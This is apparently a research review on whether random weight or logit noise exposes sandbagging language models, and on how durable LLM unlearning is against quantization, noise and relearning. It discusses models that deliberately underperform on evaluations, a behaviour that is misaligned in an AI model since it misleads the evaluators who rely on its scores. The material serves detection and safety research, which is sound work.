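Noise can also raise the score of a model that nobody trained or told to underperform. Gan and Isola added noise to ordinary pretrained models and found many copies that did better than the original on a particular task. They call these copies task experts, and a region of weights with many experts a thicket. A higher score under noise therefore does not by itself show that a model was sandbagging.

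### Solution density

Gan and Isola define solution density as the probability that a random noised copy beats the original by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where s is the score on a task. They used absolute noise with σ = 0.001 on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Between the smallest and largest models, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K. It rose from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

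If noise changed which questions a copy got right without changing its true accuracy, about half of the copies would match or beat the original by luck. Much of the rise in this share with model size may therefore mean only that this amount of noise no longer damages large models, which also have wider basins. The share of copies that beat the original by at least five percentage points also grew with model size. That is better evidence of real improvement, although luck contributes there too.

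Random noise can often improve a model that withholds nothing, because pretraining lowers the average loss over all kinds of text and so rarely leaves the weights at a minimum for any single task. The task's loss then has a slope, and a random step is as likely to go down it as up. Suppose the gradient has a norm of 10 and the Hessian has a trace of 1,000. With σ = 0.001, the slope typically changes the loss by 0.01 in either direction and the curvature adds only 0.0005, so about 48% of copies improve. If the trace were 20 times as large, only about 16% would improve, so more copies improve when the loss is flatter.

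Gan and Isola found a similar pattern in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. When the network was pretrained on a mixture of sine waves, lines and other shapes, some noised copies continued a straight line better than the original. When it was pretrained on lines alone, the original was already nearly perfect and noise could not improve it. Without pretraining, no noised copy did the task well.

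They also report that the copies are specialists, meaning that the ones that do best on one task often do worse on others. Their measure of this is 1 minus the average correlation between the copies' rankings on different tasks, and it increases with model size. But luck also makes rankings less correlated. If noise changes larger models less, luck will account for more of the differences between their copies' scores, which will also raise the measure.

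### Choosing fifty copies and letting them vote

Gan and Isola turned these findings into a method called RandOpt. It creates up to 5,000 noised copies of a model, scores each on a set of training questions and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each test question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%. In most of their comparisons, RandOpt matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods given the same amount of training computation, but it needs 50 answers to every test question.

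They considered whether the noise might have been undoing sandbagging. Their best evidence against this is OLMo-3-7B, a base model whose published training data and methods include no intentional sandbagging. RandOpt raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 31.3% to 59.3%. They also point out that very small models improved, although sandbagging is usually considered a behavior of larger ones. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct went from 39.9% to 54.1% on GSM8K. Yet in the density measurement, essentially none of this model's copies matched the original on GSM8K. The settings differed somewhat, but the contrast suggests that much of the gain came from the vote rather than from better individual copies.

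Some of the gain also came from formatting. In one analysis of GSM8K, a strict checker accepted an answer only if it came after a particular marker. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RandOpt scored 86.7% under this checker. That score included 19.0 percentage points from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 from questions it had got wrong. RandOpt lost only 0.7 points on questions the original model had answered correctly.

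These figures imply that the original scored about 56%, so the total gain was about 31 points. In Gan and Isola's main results, the same model started at 79.8% and reached 87.1%, a gain of only 7 points, presumably because the scoring was more lenient. The 12.3 points attributed to reasoning also come from comparing one answer from the original with a vote among 50 copies, so they don't show that any single copy reasons better.

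### Random biases on the output

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains with the released code, then tested how much of the network needs noise to produce them. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, adding noise to any single component of the first layer recovered at least 85% of the gain.

They then left every weight unchanged and added random biases to the logits:

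ℓ′ = ℓ + σz,

where ℓ is the list of logits and z contains one Gaussian number for each token in the vocabulary. Each "copy" is now the same model with a different z, which stays fixed for every token it writes and every question it answers. With σ = 2, the value they used for this model, a token one standard deviation above average becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to an average token. Such a bias can reverse a close choice between two tokens but not one with a large margin. The selection and the vote work as in RandOpt.

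The table shows results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500.

| Method | Copies tried | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | none | 63.3% |
| Weight noise, vote among the best 50 | 1,000 | 74.7% |
| Weight noise, vote among the best 50 | 5,000 | 80.7% |
| Logit noise, vote among the best 50 | 1,000 | 81.3% |
| Original model, vote among 50 sampled answers | none | 77.7% |

Logit noise scored 81.3% to weight noise's 80.7% with a fifth as many copies, but the test had only 300 questions, so the difference is two questions. Dufour and colleagues also ran a more closely matched comparison, using 5,000 copies for both methods and Gan and Isola's prompts and scoring. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit noise was better in three, all on reasoning tasks, and worse in three, all on other kinds of task.

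On one task, sorting chemical reactions into ten types, both kinds of noise raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 6.3% to 31.9%. The gain reflected no skill, because a program that always named the most common type would also score 31.9%. The other Qwen models ended at or within a fraction of a point of the same figure, so the voters had probably learned to favor one answer.

### Why weight noise can act like logit noise

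To explain why the two kinds of noise have similar effects, Dufour and colleagues use a first-order approximation:

ℓ(θ + ε) ≈ ℓ(θ) + Jε.

If the weight noise ε is small, its main effect is to add Jε to the logits, where J is the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every weight. This approximation was tested by running OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and its noised copies on the same fixed text and looking at the positions where noise changed the most likely token. The approximation predicted the same new token at 89.7% of these positions when the noise level σ was 0.001, 75.9% when it was 0.002, and 25.3% when it was 0.006.

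This argument supports their conclusion less strongly than the accuracy results do. Any change to the weights can only affect the answer through the logits. The shift Jε also varies with the input text, whereas logit noise adds the same shift everywhere. The approximation makes it plausible that logit noise can replace weight noise, but only the measured scores show that it can. The approximation also becomes inaccurate well below σ = 0.01, the upper limit in the original sandbagging experiments.

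Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains don't depend on useful structure in the weights around a pretrained model, but they don't rule out that such structure exists. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion weights, and they note that larger models may show effects that logit noise cannot reproduce. Gan and Isola found the highest densities in models above that size.

For the models tested, the comparison suggests that many wrong answers depended on close choices between tokens. A gain from random noise is evidence of small margins, but it doesn't show how early or how broadly the model learned anything.

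### How voting raises the score

A vote can be right far more often than any of the voters, so it can beat the original model even if none of the voters does. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 20% of the time, with the rest scattered over many others. A vote among 50 such answers is right about 97% of the time.

The original model can produce this variety by sampling its tokens at random, without weight noise or fixed logit biases. In the table above, a vote among such samples beat weight noise with 1,000 copies. Gan and Isola had found this kind of voting weaker than RandOpt and cited that as a further reason to doubt that sandbagging explained their results. But they report a voting score of 66.8% for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, while Dufour and colleagues got 92.0% using the original prompts and scoring. The earlier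 comparison may therefore have understated how well voting works alone.

Selecting the noised copies that perform best matters more for weaker models, whose most common answer is often wrong. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 34.3% by voting at the best sampling setting and 37.4% with weight noise. Selection is possible with weight noise because a copy that does well on the selection questions keeps the same noise on the test questions. Ordinary sampling makes new random choices each time, so it produces no fixed variant to select.

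The benefit of voting also depends on which questions each copy gets right. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) scaled the noise differently for each type of weight matrix. On GSM8K, this method beat ordinary RandOpt with less than a tenth as many copies. Most of the improvement came from how the correct answers were spread among the copies. Individual copies were not much more likely to score highly than those from ordinary RandOpt.

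### What one copy achieves alone

A single noisy copy improves on the original model much less than a vote among several does. In Yoshihara and Hamade's experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the original model scored 12.4% on new Countdown questions, the best of 3,000 noisy copies scored 16.2%, and a vote among 25 copies scored 39.1%.

In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) compared selection scores with test scores. They made 1,000 noised copies of the same Qwen model and kept the one that scored highest on the selection questions.

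| Test | Original, selection questions | Chosen copy, selection questions | Original, new questions | Chosen copy, new questions | Vote among 20, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 58.0% | 63.3% | 41.0% | 39.8% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K | 72.0% | 79.3% | 61.5% | 66.1% | 72.4% |

On MATH-500, the chosen copy's five-point gain disappeared on new questions, while the vote still gained more than twelve points. On GSM8K, the chosen copy kept more than half of its gain. Noise can therefore produce a better model, but a high score on the questions used to select a copy is poor evidence that the copy is better.

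A single copy sometimes improves a lot. Cendra and colleagues also used a more directed search. It once found a version of the 3-billion-weight model that scored 34.5% on new Countdown questions, compared with 15.5% for the original, but they never found that version again.

A model with a very low clean score can have a large improvement ratio without sandbagging. In the same experiments, the 0.5-billion-weight model was simply very bad at the Countdown puzzle. It scored 0.35% on new questions, and its chosen copies averaged 6.8%. That ratio of about 19 is nearly twice Phi-3-medium's ratio when prompted to sandbag.

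### A constant push inside the model

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer a reason why random changes might sometimes bring out real ability. They fine-tuned 18 language models with LoRA and split what LoRA added into an average shared by all inputs and a remainder that varied from input to input. Across 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks, the shared part alone preserved 85% of the gain and the varying part alone preserved 61%, so either part could produce most of the improvement.

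Stronger evidence comes from training only a constant shift, which is one vector per layer that the model adds to its activations. Average accuracy was 74.6% with the shift, 74.5% with LoRA and 62.0% without either. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift consisted of about 40,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA. Since the shift is the same for every question, any difference in how the model handles two questions must come from its original weights. Some of the gain may still come from learning which answers or formats a task requires.

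A constant shift works only after pretraining has built the ability it brings out. Gröger and colleagues tested this by training early versions of OLMo-2-7B to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA succeeded with at least 40 of the writing systems, but its shared part alone produced none. After 105 billion tokens, the shared part alone produced 37 to 40.

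In their account, random noise creates an expert when the shift it causes in the model's activations happens to fall within a region of helpful shifts. Random search should then succeed more often when that region is wider. To measure its width, they trained shifts for nine behaviors, such as answering in French, using bullet points or copying the input. They scaled each shift to seven sizes and rotated it from its trained direction by nine angles. They defined the width as the share of these combinations that kept at least half of the trained shift's gain. Typically, a shift kept at least half its gain at 0.61 to 1.86 times its original size, or when rotated by up to 50 degrees.

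They then made 300 copies at each of several noise levels by adding random noise to the weights. They chose the 20 copies that did best on 32 questions and tested those on 64 new ones. A copy counted as an expert if it remained fluent and gained at least ten percentage points on the new questions. On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the retested copies were experts, but the figure was 3% or less in 10 of the 18 models. About one copy in 20 with a true accuracy of 50% would gain that much on 64 questions by luck, so there is little evidence of real experts in those ten models.

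For the nine behaviors, the search found experts in only 12 of 162 combinations of model and behavior. It found none in the quarter with the narrowest regions and succeeded in 17% of the quarter with the widest. The rank correlation between width and the share of experts was 0.43 in the eight models with at least one expert and 0.27 across all 18 models, so width predicts success only moderately. Models also performed a behavior better after training when its region was wider, so some other property, such as how easy the behavior is, could explain part of the correlation.

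The experts on GSM8K only partly resembled trained shifts. The change in an expert's activations had a median cosine similarity of 0.23 with the change from a trained shift. When Gröger and colleagues trained constant shifts to imitate the experts' answers, the shifts kept 48% of the experts' improvement. Shifts that imitated a model with a trained shift kept 92%. A constant shift seems to account for about half of the experts' improvement.

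### Controls for interpreting a gain

An evaluator who sees a score rise under noise can test the possible explanations separately.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Rescore the original's answers with a lenient checker, or show it the expected format | The original catches up |
| Favoring a common answer | Compare with a program that always gives that answer | The program scores about as well |
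| Output diversity | Take a majority vote among samples from the original, without noise | The vote gains as much |
| Selection | Test one chosen copy on held-out questions | The gain disappears |
| Shifted token preferences | Use logit noise with the same number of copies and the same selection | Logit noise gains as much |
| Hidden ability | Test one noised copy on held-out questions with a lenient checker | The gain remains |

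Testing a single copy removes the effects of both voting and selection, but only if the evaluator chooses the copy before seeing any test results. Lžičař, in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, searched for Countdown experts near Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The results were mixed under this rule and better when the test questions helped pick the copy. The evaluator also needs enough questions, since a gain of three or four points on 300 questions could easily be luck.

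The original sandbagging experiments scored each copy separately, so voting cannot explain their gains. Selection and formatting could still contribute, particularly to small ratios, but they are unlikely to explain Mistral Large's perfect scores.

Logit noise needs the most careful interpretation, because it could also uncover an ability that a model is withholding. For example, the small Qwen model that sandbagged by skipping its reasoning might have recovered if a fixed bias had favored a different opening word. Success with logit noise therefore shows only that the gain doesn't require changes inside the network. If weight noise recovered much more than well-tuned logit noise, an internal suppression mechanism would be more plausible. Dufour and colleagues did not try logit noise on sandbagging models, so it is unclear how well this comparison would work.

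A gain that remains after every control shows that the model had an ability it was not displaying, but not that anything was suppressing it. Ordinary models also perform below their potential, as the 12.6-point average gain from constant shifts suggests. To argue that a model is sandbagging, an evaluator could run the same noise test on a closely related model that has a similar clean score but lacks the suspect training, and check whether the suspect model gains more. Even if it does, the training may have damaged its performance by accident, as it may have in Oak, so the evaluator would need other evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

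## Noise tolerance and the durability of unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge or a capability from a finished model. The target might be the text of a copyrighted book or facts that would help someone make a weapon. Developers use unlearning because training a new model without the unwanted data usually costs too much. But like a password-locked model, an unlearned model may fail questions about material that its weights still contain. A small amount of further training, known as relearning, can bring the material back. If random noise also disrupts the suppression, developers could use a noise test to tell when relearning will be easy.

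### Why a model's answers cannot show whether knowledge is gone

Most unlearning methods push the model away from the right answers on a forget set and try to preserve its behavior on a retain set. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is more stable than gradient ascent and makes the forget set's text less probable than it was under the original model. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) moves the model's activations on forget-set text toward a random vector. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions are enough to show what knowledge remains.

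Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption under ideal conditions in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the oracle, on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until almost no difference remained and it appeared to have completely forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialized network trained to match the oracle in the same way learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The models had behaved almost identically before the Korean training, so the bilingual model's faster relearning must have come from what remained in its weights.

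Fast relearning is hard to interpret without such an oracle, because the further training may teach the facts again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that avoids this problem. It defines a fact as removed when the weights no longer depend on it. For example, if a model had fully lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights would have been the same had the true year been 1949, apart from chance variation in training.

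To approximate this definition, they collected facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, retrained it on 628, and tested it on 157 others. The retraining could not teach the model the 157 test facts, so any that came back must have been in the weights already. They measured the result with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the retrained unlearned model / accuracy of the retrained original model,

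where both accuracies are for the test facts. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method they tried, as long as the unlearning had done little harm to other abilities. When they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material.

The results differed for knowledge learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on randomly generated birthdays before unlearning them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for two other methods. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so little of the knowledge remained after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. This is some evidence that recently learned knowledge is less entrenched, but it comes from one dataset, and the birthdays had also appeared in far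 fewer contexts in the model's training than major historical events had.

A high recovery rate proves that the information was present, but a low one is inconclusive, because retraining on some facts might not restore the others if the model suppressed each fact in a different part of the network. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case by teaching a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearning some of them using only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

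### Rounding the weights can restore forgotten text

Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits, a process called quantization, so that the model needs less memory. One simple form is

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹,

where N is the number of bits and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the block. If the largest weight is 0.08, the step Δ is 0.01 at 4 bits and about 0.0006 at 8 bits.

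Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization, a routine step, can undo unlearning. They used MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with methods that tried to preserve other abilities retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The table shows how closely different models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the original text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

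| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, held close to the original on the retain set | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The last row is a control. Rounding did not help a model that had never trained on the novels, so in the other models it must have uncovered text still in the weights. The percentages after rounding depend on whether the baseline is the rounded or unrounded original. Zhang and colleagues say the first unlearned model in the table recovered to about 89%, which matches 75.6 divided by the rounded original's 85.3. Compared with the unrounded original, the figure is 76%.

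A model trained with gradient ascent and no retain set scored zero on the targeted knowledge before and after rounding, but it also scored zero on the knowledge it was supposed to keep. A model can therefore pass a rounding or noise test because it is broken.

### How rounding error differs from random noise

Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation is Δ/√12, or about 0.003 for the 4-bit example above. That is similar in size to the noise researchers add in weight noise tests. At 8 bits, the standard deviation is only about 0.0002, which may be why 8-bit rounding restored so little.

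Unlike noise, rounding is deterministic, and it can remove the differences between two models' weights. Suppose a weight was 0.0312 in the original model and 0.0313 after unlearning. Both round to 0.03, so the change made by unlearning disappears. Gaussian noise would scatter the unlearned weight around 0.0313. Zhang and colleagues explain their result by noting that unlearning typically uses a very low learning rate, so most weights barely move and round to the same values as in the original model.

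The explanation is probably incomplete. If unlearning moves a weight by 0.0001 and the rounding step is 0.01, the weight has about a 1% chance of crossing a rounding boundary and moving by a full 0.01. Over many weights, the average change is still about 0.0001. So besides canceling some of the unlearning, rounding replaces many small, precise changes with a few large ones, which is more like adding noise.

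In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to curvature instead. When they moved an unlearned model's weights along two random directions, the forget loss changed much more sharply than the retain loss. This suggests that ordinary noise could also disrupt the forgetting. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add Gaussian noise to the same model, with the same standard deviation as the rounding error. If the noise restored as much text as rounding did, the forgetting would be fragile in general. If it restored much less, the return to shared values would matter more.

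### Making unlearning survive rounding

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, uses a higher learning rate but updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. For the first unlearned model in the table, it reduced the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4. It also lowered the score for retained knowledge from 51.3 to 35.5.

Wang and colleagues train against rounding directly. They estimate how sensitive the forget and retain losses are to each weight, then look for weights with a high ratio of forget to retain sensitivity. During unlearning, they round the rows that contain these weights, so the model has to forget with the rounded values in place. Combined with gradient ascent, this reduced the 4-bit score on the novels to 6.2, with retained knowledge at 32.2. Combined with NPO, it gave a score of 19.0, compared with 16.1 for SURE, but retained more knowledge.

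Other recent methods hold up under rounding without being trained to resist it. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a score of 0.87 on the novels after rounding to 4 bits, almost the same as before. On the news articles, the score rose by 4.69 points to 5.79.

Unlearning that survives rounding can still be reversed by further training. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) used gradient ascent to lower the forget-set score of Yi-6B, a 6-billion-weight model, from 78.90 to zero. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, using special prompts and supplying examples in the prompt all failed to reverse this, but further training raised the score to 78.21.

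### Unlearning against the most favorable nearby recovery

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as an opponent that moves the weights a short distance to bring knowledge back. Their objective is

minimize over θ: [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ)] + λR(θ).

Here F is the forget loss, which is low when the model does badly on the forget set, R is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. The inner maximization finds the weight change δ, of size at most ρ, that restores the most knowledge. The outer minimization finds weights for which even that change restores little.

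This applies sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which also made pretrained models more robust, to the forget loss. After SAM's single step of length ρ up the slope of F, the loss is approximately

F(θ) + ρ‖∇F(θ)‖,

where ∇F is the gradient of F. With F = 1, a gradient of length 20 and ρ = 0.01, it is 1.2. The training therefore favors weights around which the forget loss has only a gentle slope.

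Randomized smoothing replaces the worst change with an average over Gaussian noise, so it favors weights where the trace of F's Hessian is small. This trains the forgetting to withstand the same kind of change that a weight noise test makes. Fan and colleagues compared both methods, along with three other ways to smooth the loss, on the biology questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned each unlearned copy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, on a few forget-set examples. The middle columns show accuracy on the hazardous questions, where guessing gives 25%, and the last column shows general knowledge before relearning.

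| Unlearning method | No relearning | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with randomized smoothing | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% | 46% |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% | 45% |
| NPO with curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% | 43% |
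| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Smoothing, which trains the model against random noise, gave some protection against relearning, but most of it was gone after three passes. SAM resisted relearning much better in that test. With 60 examples, however, even the SAM model relearned most of what it had lost. Damage to general ability could also slow relearning, but it doesn't explain why SAM did better than smoothing, since the smoothed model had the lower MMLU score.

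All five smoothing methods made the forget-set loss visibly flatter along two random directions, but their results after three passes still ranged from 41% to 58%. Models can therefore look similarly flat under random changes and differ greatly in how well they resist relearning, although two directions are not a full measurement of noise tolerance.

SAM also made the unlearning more resistant to adversarial prompts and to fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as news articles and mathematics problems. This may be partly because ordinary NPO barely changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer. With smoothing, those predictions changed too, so the unlearning no longer had the weakness that makes refusals easy to undo.

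### Why relearning can find what noise misses

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the difference between noise and relearning. It divides a model's activations on the forget set into perpendicular components, some of which vary much more than others. In a simplified model of training, each component returns toward its original value at a rate proportional to the square of its strength. Relearning therefore first restores the components that matter most for the forgotten material, while random noise is not directed at particular components. The theory also implies that unlearning will last longer if it changes the weaker components.

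SAM guards only against weight changes of a chosen size, ρ. Fan and colleagues used ρ = 0.01. They found little benefit at 0.001, and at 0.1 the unlearning itself worked less well. SAM's resistance also fell substantially when Lee and colleagues increased relearning from 40 steps to 500. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) similarly reports that several well-known unlearning methods all failed to prevent relearning under full fine-tuning on about 1,000 biology questions, when enough learning rates were tried.

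### Forgetting enough and then stopping

SAM can also make a model forget more than it needs to. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, address this by setting a target for forgetting:

minimize the retain loss, subject to L(θ + δ) ≥ α,

where L is the ordinary loss on the forget set, α is the target, and δ is the nearby change that lowers L the most. The condition requires the model to remain bad at the forgotten material even after the most favorable small recovery.

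A multiplier λ controls the pressure to forget. Each step replaces it with

max(0, λ + μ(α − L)),

where μ sets how quickly the pressure adjusts. Suppose α = 5, λ = 0.2 and μ = 0.1. If L is only 3, the multiplier rises to 0.4. If L is 8, it falls to zero, and training concerns only the retain set until the loss drops below the target again.

On WMDP, Choi and colleagues tuned several methods until the models were close to guessing on hazardous questions. The original model scored 58.1% on MMLU, SAUL's model scored 54.2%, and the model from Fan and colleagues' method scored 41.4%, so SAUL does much less damage for the same apparent forgetting. It is less clear that the forgetting lasts as long. Choi and colleagues say that tolerating small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks, and they offer no formal guarantee against relearning.

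Researchers also disagree about whether unlearning should aim for a flat loss landscape. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, studied image classifiers and proved, for a simple network, that SAM loses its usual resistance to memorizing noise when it has to unlearn examples. Their best method, Sharp MinMax, splits the model into two parts, training one with SAM on the retained images and making the loss on the forgotten images sharper in the other. This worked especially well for images that the original model had strongly memorized. Their measures of success included whether an outsider could tell that the model had once trained on an image, but this doesn't measure how much training would restore what the model had forgotten.

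### Damaging the weights on purpose

Lee and colleagues damage a model's weights to destroy stored knowledge. They found that distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, can teach a new network an unlearned model's behavior without passing on its hidden abilities. Distilling into a new network takes a lot of compute, so their method, UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs), reuses part of the old one.

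They first suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method. They then make a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN.

Here θ is the suppressed model's weights and N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network. The mixing coefficient α controls the overall damage, and β controls the size of the noise. With α = 0 the copy is unchanged, and with α = β = 1 it is a new network. Training the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model then restores the wanted abilities without demonstrating the unwanted one.

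Shrinking the weights causes most of the damage. In one main comparison, α was 0.6 and β was 0.1, so each weight kept 40% of its value and received noise only 6% as large as normal initialization. Varying β made much less difference than varying α, and setting β to zero also worked.

More damage made relearning slower. In the language experiment, even α = 0.2 slowed it noticeably, and resistance to relearning grew roughly in proportion to the compute used. When the unwanted ability was multiplication and division, resistance did not improve meaningfully until about α = 0.55. The gradual increase suggests that traces of an ability can survive considerable damage and still make relearning easier.

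At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. It also held up through 500 steps of relearning, by which point SAM had lost much of its effect. UNDO takes much more computation than ordinary unlearning, but a developer who already plans to distill a model could unlearn first and add little to the total.

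The results were weaker in a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues used the method to remove the hazardous knowledge in WMDP from Gemma-2-2B, with α = 0.25 and β = 0, so they shrank the weights without adding noise. Relearning became slower, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

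UNDO uses noise to damage the whole network heavily, then relies on further training to repair only what the developer wants. A weight noise test can reveal hidden knowledge only if that knowledge survives the noise, so UNDO's success doesn't show whether light noise would reveal suppressed knowledge.

### Noise in the activations during unlearning

Some methods add noise to activations rather than weights, often for a different purpose. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found that one word from the forget set can make an unlearned model answer a harmless question badly. They compare the word to a backdoor trigger. During unlearning, they add small Gaussian noise to the model's activations on retain-set text, which makes the model less sensitive to such words. They use "robustness" to mean that useful answers remain stable,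 not that the forgotten knowledge stays removed.

RepNoise, by contrast, is meant to prevent relearning by making a model's activations on harmful text resemble noise. Deeb and Roger overcame it by trying many learning rates and training lengths. Their retrained model reached about the same accuracy as a fine-tuned copy of the original.

### Whether noise tolerance predicts the cost of relearning

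Nobody appears to have shown that tolerance to random weight noise predicts how easily models relearn removed knowledge across unlearning methods. If noise or rounding restores the knowledge, the weights still held it, and further training will probably restore it too. Existing results suggest that a failure to restore it is less informative, because relearning may still be easy, as it was for Yi-6B.

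Researchers have tested other ways to predict relearning without carrying it out. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the distance an unlearned model has moved from the original predicts relearning poorly. It instead uses the forget-retain alignment gap, which reflects whether the changes fall mainly on weights that matter for the forgotten material and avoid those that matter for everything else.

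*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares a measure of structural change inside the model with the accuracy that relearning restores. Across 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation was 0.65, meaning that versions that had changed more tended to regain more accuracy. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that unlearning barely affected has little accuracy to regain. Some heavily changed versions also regained little, but only because their general abilities had collapsed.

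A direct experiment would start with one model and unlearn the same facts with many methods, each at several strengths. Researchers would then select versions with similar accuracy on those facts and similar general ability. They would also include a model trained without the facts as a reference for real removal.

They would then add the same noise to every version, using several seeds, and record the smallest σ at which a stated share of the forgotten knowledge returned. They would also need to add the same noise to the original model, because noise that destroys the facts there cannot reveal them in the other versions. They would measure knowledge by likelihood scores above chance, not by generated answers.

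To measure how quickly each version relearns, the researchers would train it on some of the facts and count the steps needed to restore half of the lost accuracy on the others. They would use the fastest learning rate for each version, so that a method could not look durable just because the rate suited it badly. They would also need several datasets, because the results can depend on the dataset. For image generators, *UNO* (2025) found that every unlearned model resisted relearning better than a retrained one on handwritten digits, but worse on photographs of faces.

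With 11 versions, a correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9, while with 50 the range would be about 0.45 to 0.8. Noise tolerance would be most useful if it predicted how much training relearning takes, both within each method and across methods, and did so better than the distance the weights had moved. Developers could then use a few noised copies to reject weak unlearning before running a full set of relearning tests.
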